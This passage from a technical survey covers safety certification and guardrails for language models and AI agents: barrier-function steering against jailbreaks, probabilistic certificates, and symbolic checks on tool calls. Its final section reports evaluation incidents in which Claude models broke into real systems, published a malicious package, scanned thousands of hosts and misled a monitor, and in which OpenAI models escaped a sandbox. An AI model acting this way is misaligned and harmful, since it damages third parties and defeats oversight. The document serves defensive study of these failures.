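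2. Train functions b₁ to b_K that are all zero or more on safe hidden states, while at least one is negative on every unsafe state.
3. Combine them into one smooth function B that never exceeds the smallest bₖ, so B(h) ≥ 0 implies that the hidden state h satisfies every condition.
4. While the model writes, treat the change in hidden state since the previous token as a motion. If it violates the barrier condition below, replace it with the closest change u that satisfies it.
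5. Add u to the previous hidden state, pass the result through the remaining layers and draw the next token.

The barrier condition is

∇B(h) · u + αB(h) ≥ 0

where ∇B is the direction in which B rises fastest and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that the hidden state is a single number, B(h) = 1 − h, and h has moved from 1.4 to 1.5. The condition becomes u ≤ −0.5α. With α = 1, the corrected state is 0.9, inside the safe set. With α = 0.01, the value in the main experiments, it is 1.395, which is still outside.

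Tran and colleagues tested the method on harmful tasks excluded from training. The table gives each figure without and with steering. The standard attacks are nine methods that also supplied training data. The adaptive attack optimizes its prompts against the defended model.

| Model | Standard attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
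|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 71.9% → 71.9% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.7% → 63.1% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 46.5% → 46.6% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 55.7% → 55.7% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

Steering had little effect on usefulness in three of the models but halved the mathematics score of the smallest. Raising α to 1 on that model cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 3%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless prompts and its general-knowledge score fell to 38%.

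The results also depend on the test. Chen and colleagues reported that their polytope cut the success rate of attacks on Ministral-8B from 56% to 3%. When Tran and colleagues trained and tested the polytope method on their own data, 24% of attacks still succeeded. Part of the difference may be that Tran and colleagues tested only on tasks they had not used in training.

#### Why BarrierSteer has no worst-case guarantee

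Tran and colleagues give two reasons why a learned barrier cannot certify that every run is safe. The training data are finite, and there are too many possible hidden states and answers to cover. A hidden state that the barrier accepts can also still lead to unsafe text, because the later layers run and the token is chosen after the check.

Wadhwa and colleagues found a similar gap in text that people can read. They examined two models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and selected cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed a security check. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, the model still had a more than 10% chance of giving a final answer that failed the check.

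The theorem behind BarrierSteer shows that each correction satisfies the barrier condition if the hidden state moves as the correction prescribes. In a real barrier certificate, the condition must hold for every state the plant can reach next. A language model's next hidden state depends on the sampled token, and the theorem does not model the sampling.

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, work out what would close such gaps for physical systems. Their encoder E compresses a state x into a smaller one, where a proof is easier. For the proof to carry over, every x whose compressed version lies in the compressed safe set must really be safe. The compressed model g must also predict the true next state f(x) with a bounded error:

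‖E(f(x)) − g(E(x))‖ ≤ γ, for every x in the domain

A smaller γ preserves more of the guarantee. This was demonstrated on a cart-pole and a pair of vehicles. For a language model, the safe set would have to meet the requirement that every text with an accepted hidden state is harmless. Tran and colleagues say a learned barrier cannot ensure this.

### Certifying one prompt or a distribution of prompts

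A different substitute keeps the proof about text but gives up the region. Wadhwa and colleagues fix a single prompt and search the tree of its possible answers, in which each branch adds one token. The size of this tree depends on the vocabulary and the length of the answer, not on the number of parameters, so the method can handle models that no ordinary verifier can bound. BEAVER, their verifier, repeats these steps:

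1. Take the most probable answer, finished or unfinished, that still needs processing.
2. If it is finished, let the oracle label it. If not, run the model once and add a branch for every possible next token.
3. Add up the probability of the answers that have passed and of those that have failed.

Suppose the probabilities of the passed answers add up to 0.60 and those of the failed answers to 0.15. The probability of an acceptable answer is then between 0.60 and 0.85. In the experiments, a prompt is safe if this probability is at least 0.9 and risky otherwise, so this prompt is proved risky. If the failed answers had added up to only 0.05, the upper bound would be 0.95 and the prompt would stay open. An open prompt is like a loose cell in that more computing would eventually settle it. It can't be like a mixed cell because it is a single point.

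The bounds are sound no matter when the search stops, but a prompt can count as "safe" even if up to one in ten answers is unacceptable. At that limit, a user who repeats the prompt ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one unacceptable answer. Even with answers capped at 16 or 32 tokens, the experiments left between 120 and 161 of 300 prompts about code security undecided, depending on the model.

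Nazeri and colleagues searched the same kind of tree, but only for harmful answers. For one prompt, they proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4 in 10 million, while ordinary sampling gave an upper limit of about 5%. Their lower bound can prove that a model can produce a harmful answer, but not that a prompt is safe.

Wadhwa and colleagues draw 300 prompts at random from a fixed collection that pairs requests with adversarial instructions. They count the prompts proved risky and calculate a confidence interval for the risky share of the whole collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy prompts are risky for each of five models. The same method could certify safety by counting the prompts proved safe. On the toxicity task, 142 of the 300 prompts were proved safe for the smallest model, so, with 95% confidence, at least 41% of the collection is safe for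 that model. The bound does not identify which untested prompts are safe.

*Lumos* (2025) describes the distribution in a written specification, which can include whole conversations. One specification has three turns, and each follow-up question depends on whether the model complied with the previous one. Another three-turn specification calls for 1,000 samples at 95% confidence. If none failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.37%.

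| Method | What it covers | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | hidden states | nothing about text |
| Tran and colleagues | one correction of a hidden state | the correction satisfies a learned condition, under assumed dynamics |
| Nazeri and colleagues | one prompt | harm has at least a certain probability |
| Wadhwa and colleagues, single prompt | one prompt | the probability of an acceptable answer lies between two bounds |
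| Wadhwa and colleagues, collection | random draws from fixed prompts | at least a certain share is risky, with stated confidence |
| *Lumos* | random draws from a specified distribution | the failure rate lies in an interval, with stated confidence |

### The case for transfer

A certified region can limit risk without covering every prompt. If a program passes only certified prompts to the model and sends all others to a person, the uncertified prompts cannot cause the model to give a harmful answer.

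Some uses have few enough inputs for this to work. Suppose an office uses a language model to write one-sentence notices, and the clerk fills in three menus with 20 options each, which gives 8,000 possible prompts. At the speed that Wadhwa and colleagues report for one graphics processor, BEAVER could process all of them in about 11 hours. Some prompts might remain undecided, and the office could remove those combinations from the menus. If the program always picks the most probable token, and the hardware gives the same result every time, each prompt has only one answer. The office would then not need BEAVER, because checking all 8,000 answers would be a complete proof relative to the oracle.

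The argument holds only if a program blocks every uncertified prompt and an oracle recognizes the harm in question. Adding a free-text field of five tokens would multiply the number of prompts by 10²⁵, so checking them all would no longer be possible.

In a physical system, the proof can leave out the language model. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys designs in which a language model occasionally sets targets or limits for a fast controller that has its own certificate. Du and Chan treat the language model's mistakes as disturbances, and the system stays stable if the controller can tolerate disturbances of that size. They call this a design template rather than a theorem because designers must still establish how large the mistakes can be in each application. A filter that accepts only targets within a certified range would bound the mistakes, whatever the language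 model proposes.

### The case against transfer

People who want a harmful answer search for a prompt that produces one. Suppose one prompt in a million makes a model give dangerous instructions. A certified failure rate of 0.0001% could be correct for randomly drawn prompts, but a user who finds one that fails gets the instructions every time and can publish it for others. The prompts people send would then no longer follow the distribution the certificate covers.

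On Gemma-2-9B with BarrierSteer, none of the standard attacks succeeded, but 53% of the adaptive ones did. Including attacks in the distribution only partly helps. Wadhwa and colleagues use 100 to 200 adversarial contexts per request, but a user can write a different one. A specification in *Lumos* can adapt its questions to the model's answers, but only by a fixed rule, which an attacker need not follow.

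This objection applies to rates and averages, which are what language models have instead of proofs, but not to a sound region. If a verifier proves a pendulum safe under every disturbance up to a limit, the proof covers the most harmful of them, whether an adversary or the wind causes it.

It also assumes that users can submit any text they choose and have a reason to look for failures. Where this isn't true, a failure rate over realistic prompts can be informative. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) studies this situation and strengthens certificates for random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning, such as those that might occur when ordinary users phrase the same question differently.

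The premise of the case against transfer holds for a public chatbot, and the premise of the case for it holds for a form with menus. A customer-service assistant with a text box is easy to misjudge because its purpose is narrow, but users can type anything into it. A certificate based on typical customer questions would therefore not limit what a hostile user can obtain.

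## Restricting AI agents to approved conditions and actions

Companies give many customer-service assistants tools, which are programs that a language model can call to look up a booking, cancel a flight or pay a refund. A language model that decides for itself which tools to call is an AI agent. The tools let developers limit the agent without certifying the model. Developers specify where the agent may work and what it may do there, and an ordinary program enforces those limits, much as a run-time guard does for an unverified controller.

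### Checking tool calls

Unlike a message to a customer, which can take any form, a tool call has a fixed structure: the name of a tool and a list of arguments, such as a ticket number. A program can check these before the call runs. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call such checks symbolic guardrails because fixed code makes the decision instead of a second language model. They consider six kinds of guardrail.

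| Guardrail | Example for an airline agent |
|---|---|
| Validation of a call | cancel a ticket only if it belongs to the customer |
| Fixed output format | reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the user |
| Order of calls | block all other tools until the customer has logged in |
| Information flow | keep other passengers' data from reaching the agent |
| User confirmation | have a program, not the model, ask the customer to confirm |
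| Response template | show a fixed summary after a cancellation |

If every tool call passes through the check, and the check expresses the rule correctly, the agent cannot execute a call that breaks the rule. This holds for every prompt, including hostile ones, which is why tool calls are the closest equivalent to a certified region in language models.

A rule about single calls can still leave a gap, just as a step-wise check on a controller can. Suppose that refunds above $50 need approval. The agent can pay the same customer ten refunds of $49, and every call passes. A better rule limits the total. Let R be the amount that the agent has refunded today, and let the guard accept a refund r only if

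R + r ≤ 500

R starts at 0 and every accepted refund leaves it at or below 500, so R never exceeds 500. The condition R ≤ 500 therefore defines an invariant set, like those used to keep a pendulum safe. The proof is much easier here because the program determines exactly how R changes, so there is no neural network to bound. The proof fails if a second agent can pay refunds without adding them to R.

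The check also depends on where its inputs come from. In one of Hong and colleagues' guardrails, the agent must supply a customer's ID when it cancels a ticket, and the program compares this ID with the ticket owner's. If the agent copies the owner's ID from the booking, the check passes even when someone else requested the cancellation. Taking the ID from the login system would prevent this.

### Which rules a program can enforce

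Hong and colleagues examined the written policies of three agents: an airline's customer-service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. The policies contained 126 requirements on the agents' behaviour, and symbolic guardrails could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. Simple checks were enough for 88 of these. The other five, all medical, required tracking the order of calls or the flow of information.

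They then ran the agents with and without guardrails, using two older OpenAI models. The prompt contained the policy in both cases. A violation means the agent broke at least one enforceable rule during a task.

| Agent and model | Enforceable requirements | Tasks with a violation, without guardrails | Tasks completed, without → with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 42 of 51 | 52% | 36% → 48% |
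| Airline, GPT-5 | 42 of 51 | 20%, and 10% unclear | 68% → 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% → 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% → 67% |
| Medical records, GPT-5, with users who try to cause violations | 34 of 57 | 62% | not measured |

With guardrails, the violation rate is zero by construction, because the program rejects every call that breaks a rule it enforces. For the medical agent, the program enforces only 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements. Most of the others need expert knowledge, such as which units are appropriate for each drug. A language model wrote most of the medical policy, so the 74% may not hold for policies that hospitals would write.

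The guardrails did not measurably reduce the agents' usefulness. The agents completed more tasks with them in every comparison, although the gains for the airline agent were too small to rule out chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a rejected call helps because the agent can see from the error message which rule it broke and try something else. Each benchmark had only 50 to 300 tasks, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

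Narrower tools also reduced violations, even without guardrails. When the medical agent had only two generic tools for reading and writing records, it broke a rule in 39% of ordinary tasks. With eight specific tools, the figure was 23%.

The requirements that the guardrails could not enforce concern the agent's tone, invented information, the order of topics in a conversation and matters of judgement. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and no simple program can recognize every way of asking. Developers could make the rule enforceable by blocking the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but then the agent could not compensate a customer who only asks for "money back".

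Many developers have not written rules that a program could check. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security and found that 61% state no policy and 24% give only vague goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents has verifiable rules that apply across tasks. Such agents often have a command-line tool whose argument can be any program, so checking the form of the call achieves little.

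### Three ways to describe where an agent may work

Rules about calls do not settle which tasks and surroundings are suitable for an agent. Three proposals address this wider question.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) extends the operational design domain from automated driving to AI systems in general. Its description of a system's domain has five categories: the application, the people involved, the parts and interfaces through which harm can arise, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at risk. Assessors go through combinations of these categories and list the hazards in each. One entry, for human health, training data and race, describes a skin-cancer classifier that misses cancers on darker skin because they were under-represented in its training data.

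Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general model for every conceivable use, just as aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs rather than aircraft in general. Categories such as "human health" organize a risk assessment, but they have no boundary that a program can check the way it can check whether an angle is below 0.5.

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an Agent Operational Envelope with five components. Their example is an agent that looks for money laundering:

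- permitted actions, such as flagging a transaction or filing a report, but not approving a loan
- subject areas, such as identity checks and sanctions
- safety properties, such as never telling a customer about a report of suspicious activity
- regulations that apply to the agent's decisions
- a level of autonomy, from suggesting actions for human approval to acting alone and reporting afterward

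A run complies with the envelope only if every step stays within the agent's permissions and subject areas and satisfies the safety properties and regulations. The certificate uses a weaker standard. A language model judges the agent's answers in test scenarios, and the agent gets approval if it passes at least 95% of them. Between 80% and 95%, a person must review it, and below 80% the system blocks deployment. An agent could therefore reveal a report to its subject in 50 of 1,000 scenarios and still get approval. A digital signature ties the certificate to one version of the code, the model and the rules, so changing any of them requires a new certificate.

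Tuan and Sanyal tested how well they could generate scenarios, but did not test whether the certificate predicts safe behaviour. Scenarios based on a structured description of an industry's rules covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios based on invented user types. The framework requires 95% coverage, and no agent in the pilot reached the threshold for approval. Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates.

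An agent can also fail while staying within its permissions. In a trial at a Vietnamese bank, an agent that screened new customers missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a rule for converting names dropped the accents from Vietnamese letters. Screening names was the agent's job, so limiting its actions would not have prevented the error. The simulation tests led to the discovery of the faulty rule.

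*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides the checks into three layers according to when the necessary information becomes available. Each layer has a contract to provide its guarantee with a certain probability if its assumption holds. One layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. The paper's example is a robot in a care home that must visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed.

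1. Before the robot observes anything, the user layer checks that the request comes from an authorized person and that the plan follows the rules. It rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours.
2. Once sensor data arrive, the operational layer checks whether the surroundings are within the approved domain. It removes a room where a clinical procedure is under way and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor.
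3. While the robot moves, the functional layer stops it when a resident steps in front of it, and limits the force of its arm. This layer can use the barrier functions and monitors that guard other physical systems.

If someone has moved the furniture in a room, the functional layer reports this to the higher layers, and the robot may need a new plan.

Bensalem and colleagues prove that a design with fewer than three separately certified stages either breaks one of their requirements or contains the same three stages inside a single component. One requirement is that authorization must not depend on anything the robot observes, so the proof does not apply to designs in which authorization depends on the robot seeing who is giving the order. The proof concerns the structure of the checks and does not establish that any robot is safe.

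| | Khlaaf | Tuan and Sanyal | Bensalem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proposal specifies | application, people, interfaces, protected characteristics and assets | actions, subject areas, safety properties, regulations and autonomy | an assumption and a guarantee for each layer |
| Who checks | developers and auditors | a language model as judge, with human review of borderline results | a separate mechanism in each layer, before and during operation |
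| What is proved | nothing | nothing, since a pass rate is only statistical evidence | three stages are necessary under the stated requirements, and their probabilities combine in a known way |
| Tests | none, only example hazards | generation of scenarios, not the certificate | none |

### How guarantees combine

The robot is safe only if all three layers keep their guarantees. Write U, O and F for the events that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. Then

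P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

If each factor is 99%, the result is 0.99³, or about 97%. Out of 1,000 runs, the user layer succeeds in 990, the operational layer in about 980 of those, and the functional layer in about 970 of those. The formula holds even if the layers don't fail independently, as long as the later percentages come from runs in which the earlier layers succeeded.

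A developer may know only how often each layer succeeds over all runs. If three layers each succeed in 99% of runs, failures affect at most 3% of runs, so at least 97% are safe. The worst case occurs when no two layers fail in the same run. If all three always fail together, 99% of runs are safe.

Additional layers lower the total here because each one guarantees something different. Backup checks on the same action can raise it. If two checks each independently miss 1% of forbidden actions, only 0.01% get past both. If both checks miss the same actions, the second adds nothing.

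Errors also accumulate over the actions of a task, as they do over the answers in a long conversation. If each action has a 99.9% chance of being safe, only 37% of runs with 1,000 actions are safe throughout. For 99% of these runs to be safe, each action must be safe with a probability of about 99.999%. By Wilks's formula, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 test actions without a failure. The formula assumes independent samples, but each of an agent's actions depends on the text before it. Bensalem and colleagues therefore call their bounds "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates".

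A symbolic guardrail is guaranteed to avoid this decline only if its assumptions hold. In that case, the probability of a forbidden call is zero at every step, so the probability of one occurring within 1,000 steps is also zero.

### A false assumption about the environment

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described tests in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, analysed these incidents further and added a fourth. The models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. They ran without the cyber safeguards of released versions, as is standard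 in such tests.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. The model recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. After failing to reach its target, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded the system was real.

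The lack of internet access was an assumption in the sense of Bensalem and colleagues' contracts. The exercise was harmless only if this assumption held, and neither Anthropic nor its partner had noticed that it was false. The first review found six such runs among 141,006, a rate of about 0.004%. Four of the six were runs of the same exercise, so the average rate over all runs is a poor estimate of the risk in one misconfigured environment.

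#### Why the model's own judgement was not enough

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. When Anthropic showed Mythos 5's tool outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% of them as signs of the real internet.

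Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with changes. When it added stronger evidence that the network was real, just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which the model mentioned this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, much the same as without the added evidence. It stopped publishing the package by the original route only when told explicitly that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

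Reminders quickly became less effective. The model stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder to stay within the named systems was the last thing in the text, but in 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

A second model that read the reasoning was not a reliable backup either. One of Anthropic's monitors caught the other incidents but missed this one after accepting Mythos 5's mistaken explanation that the environment was simulated.

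#### What a guard would have had to measure

A guard should have tested the network directly. Before each run, it could have tried to reach an outside address from every machine available to the agent, including any the agent could log in to with credentials it might find. Any successful connection would have shown that the assumption was false.

Restricting the agents during the run required checking the destination of every connection. The agents could run arbitrary commands, which are hard to check, but network traffic has a simple structure. A program can compare each numerical address with a short list of permitted ones and block the rest. Checking the company's name would not have been enough, because the real company and the fictional target had the same name.

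The guard also needed information on whether the intended target was online, because an agent that cannot complete its task has more reason to look for another target, as the research model did.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks partners to verify isolation before every evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, and monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during the run. It also recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open, which would make the second statement false.

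An agent can escape even a correctly sealed environment. Earlier in July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated test and enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. A connection test before the run would not have revealed that route. The guard therefore has to measure traffic throughout the run, from a machine that the agent cannot control.
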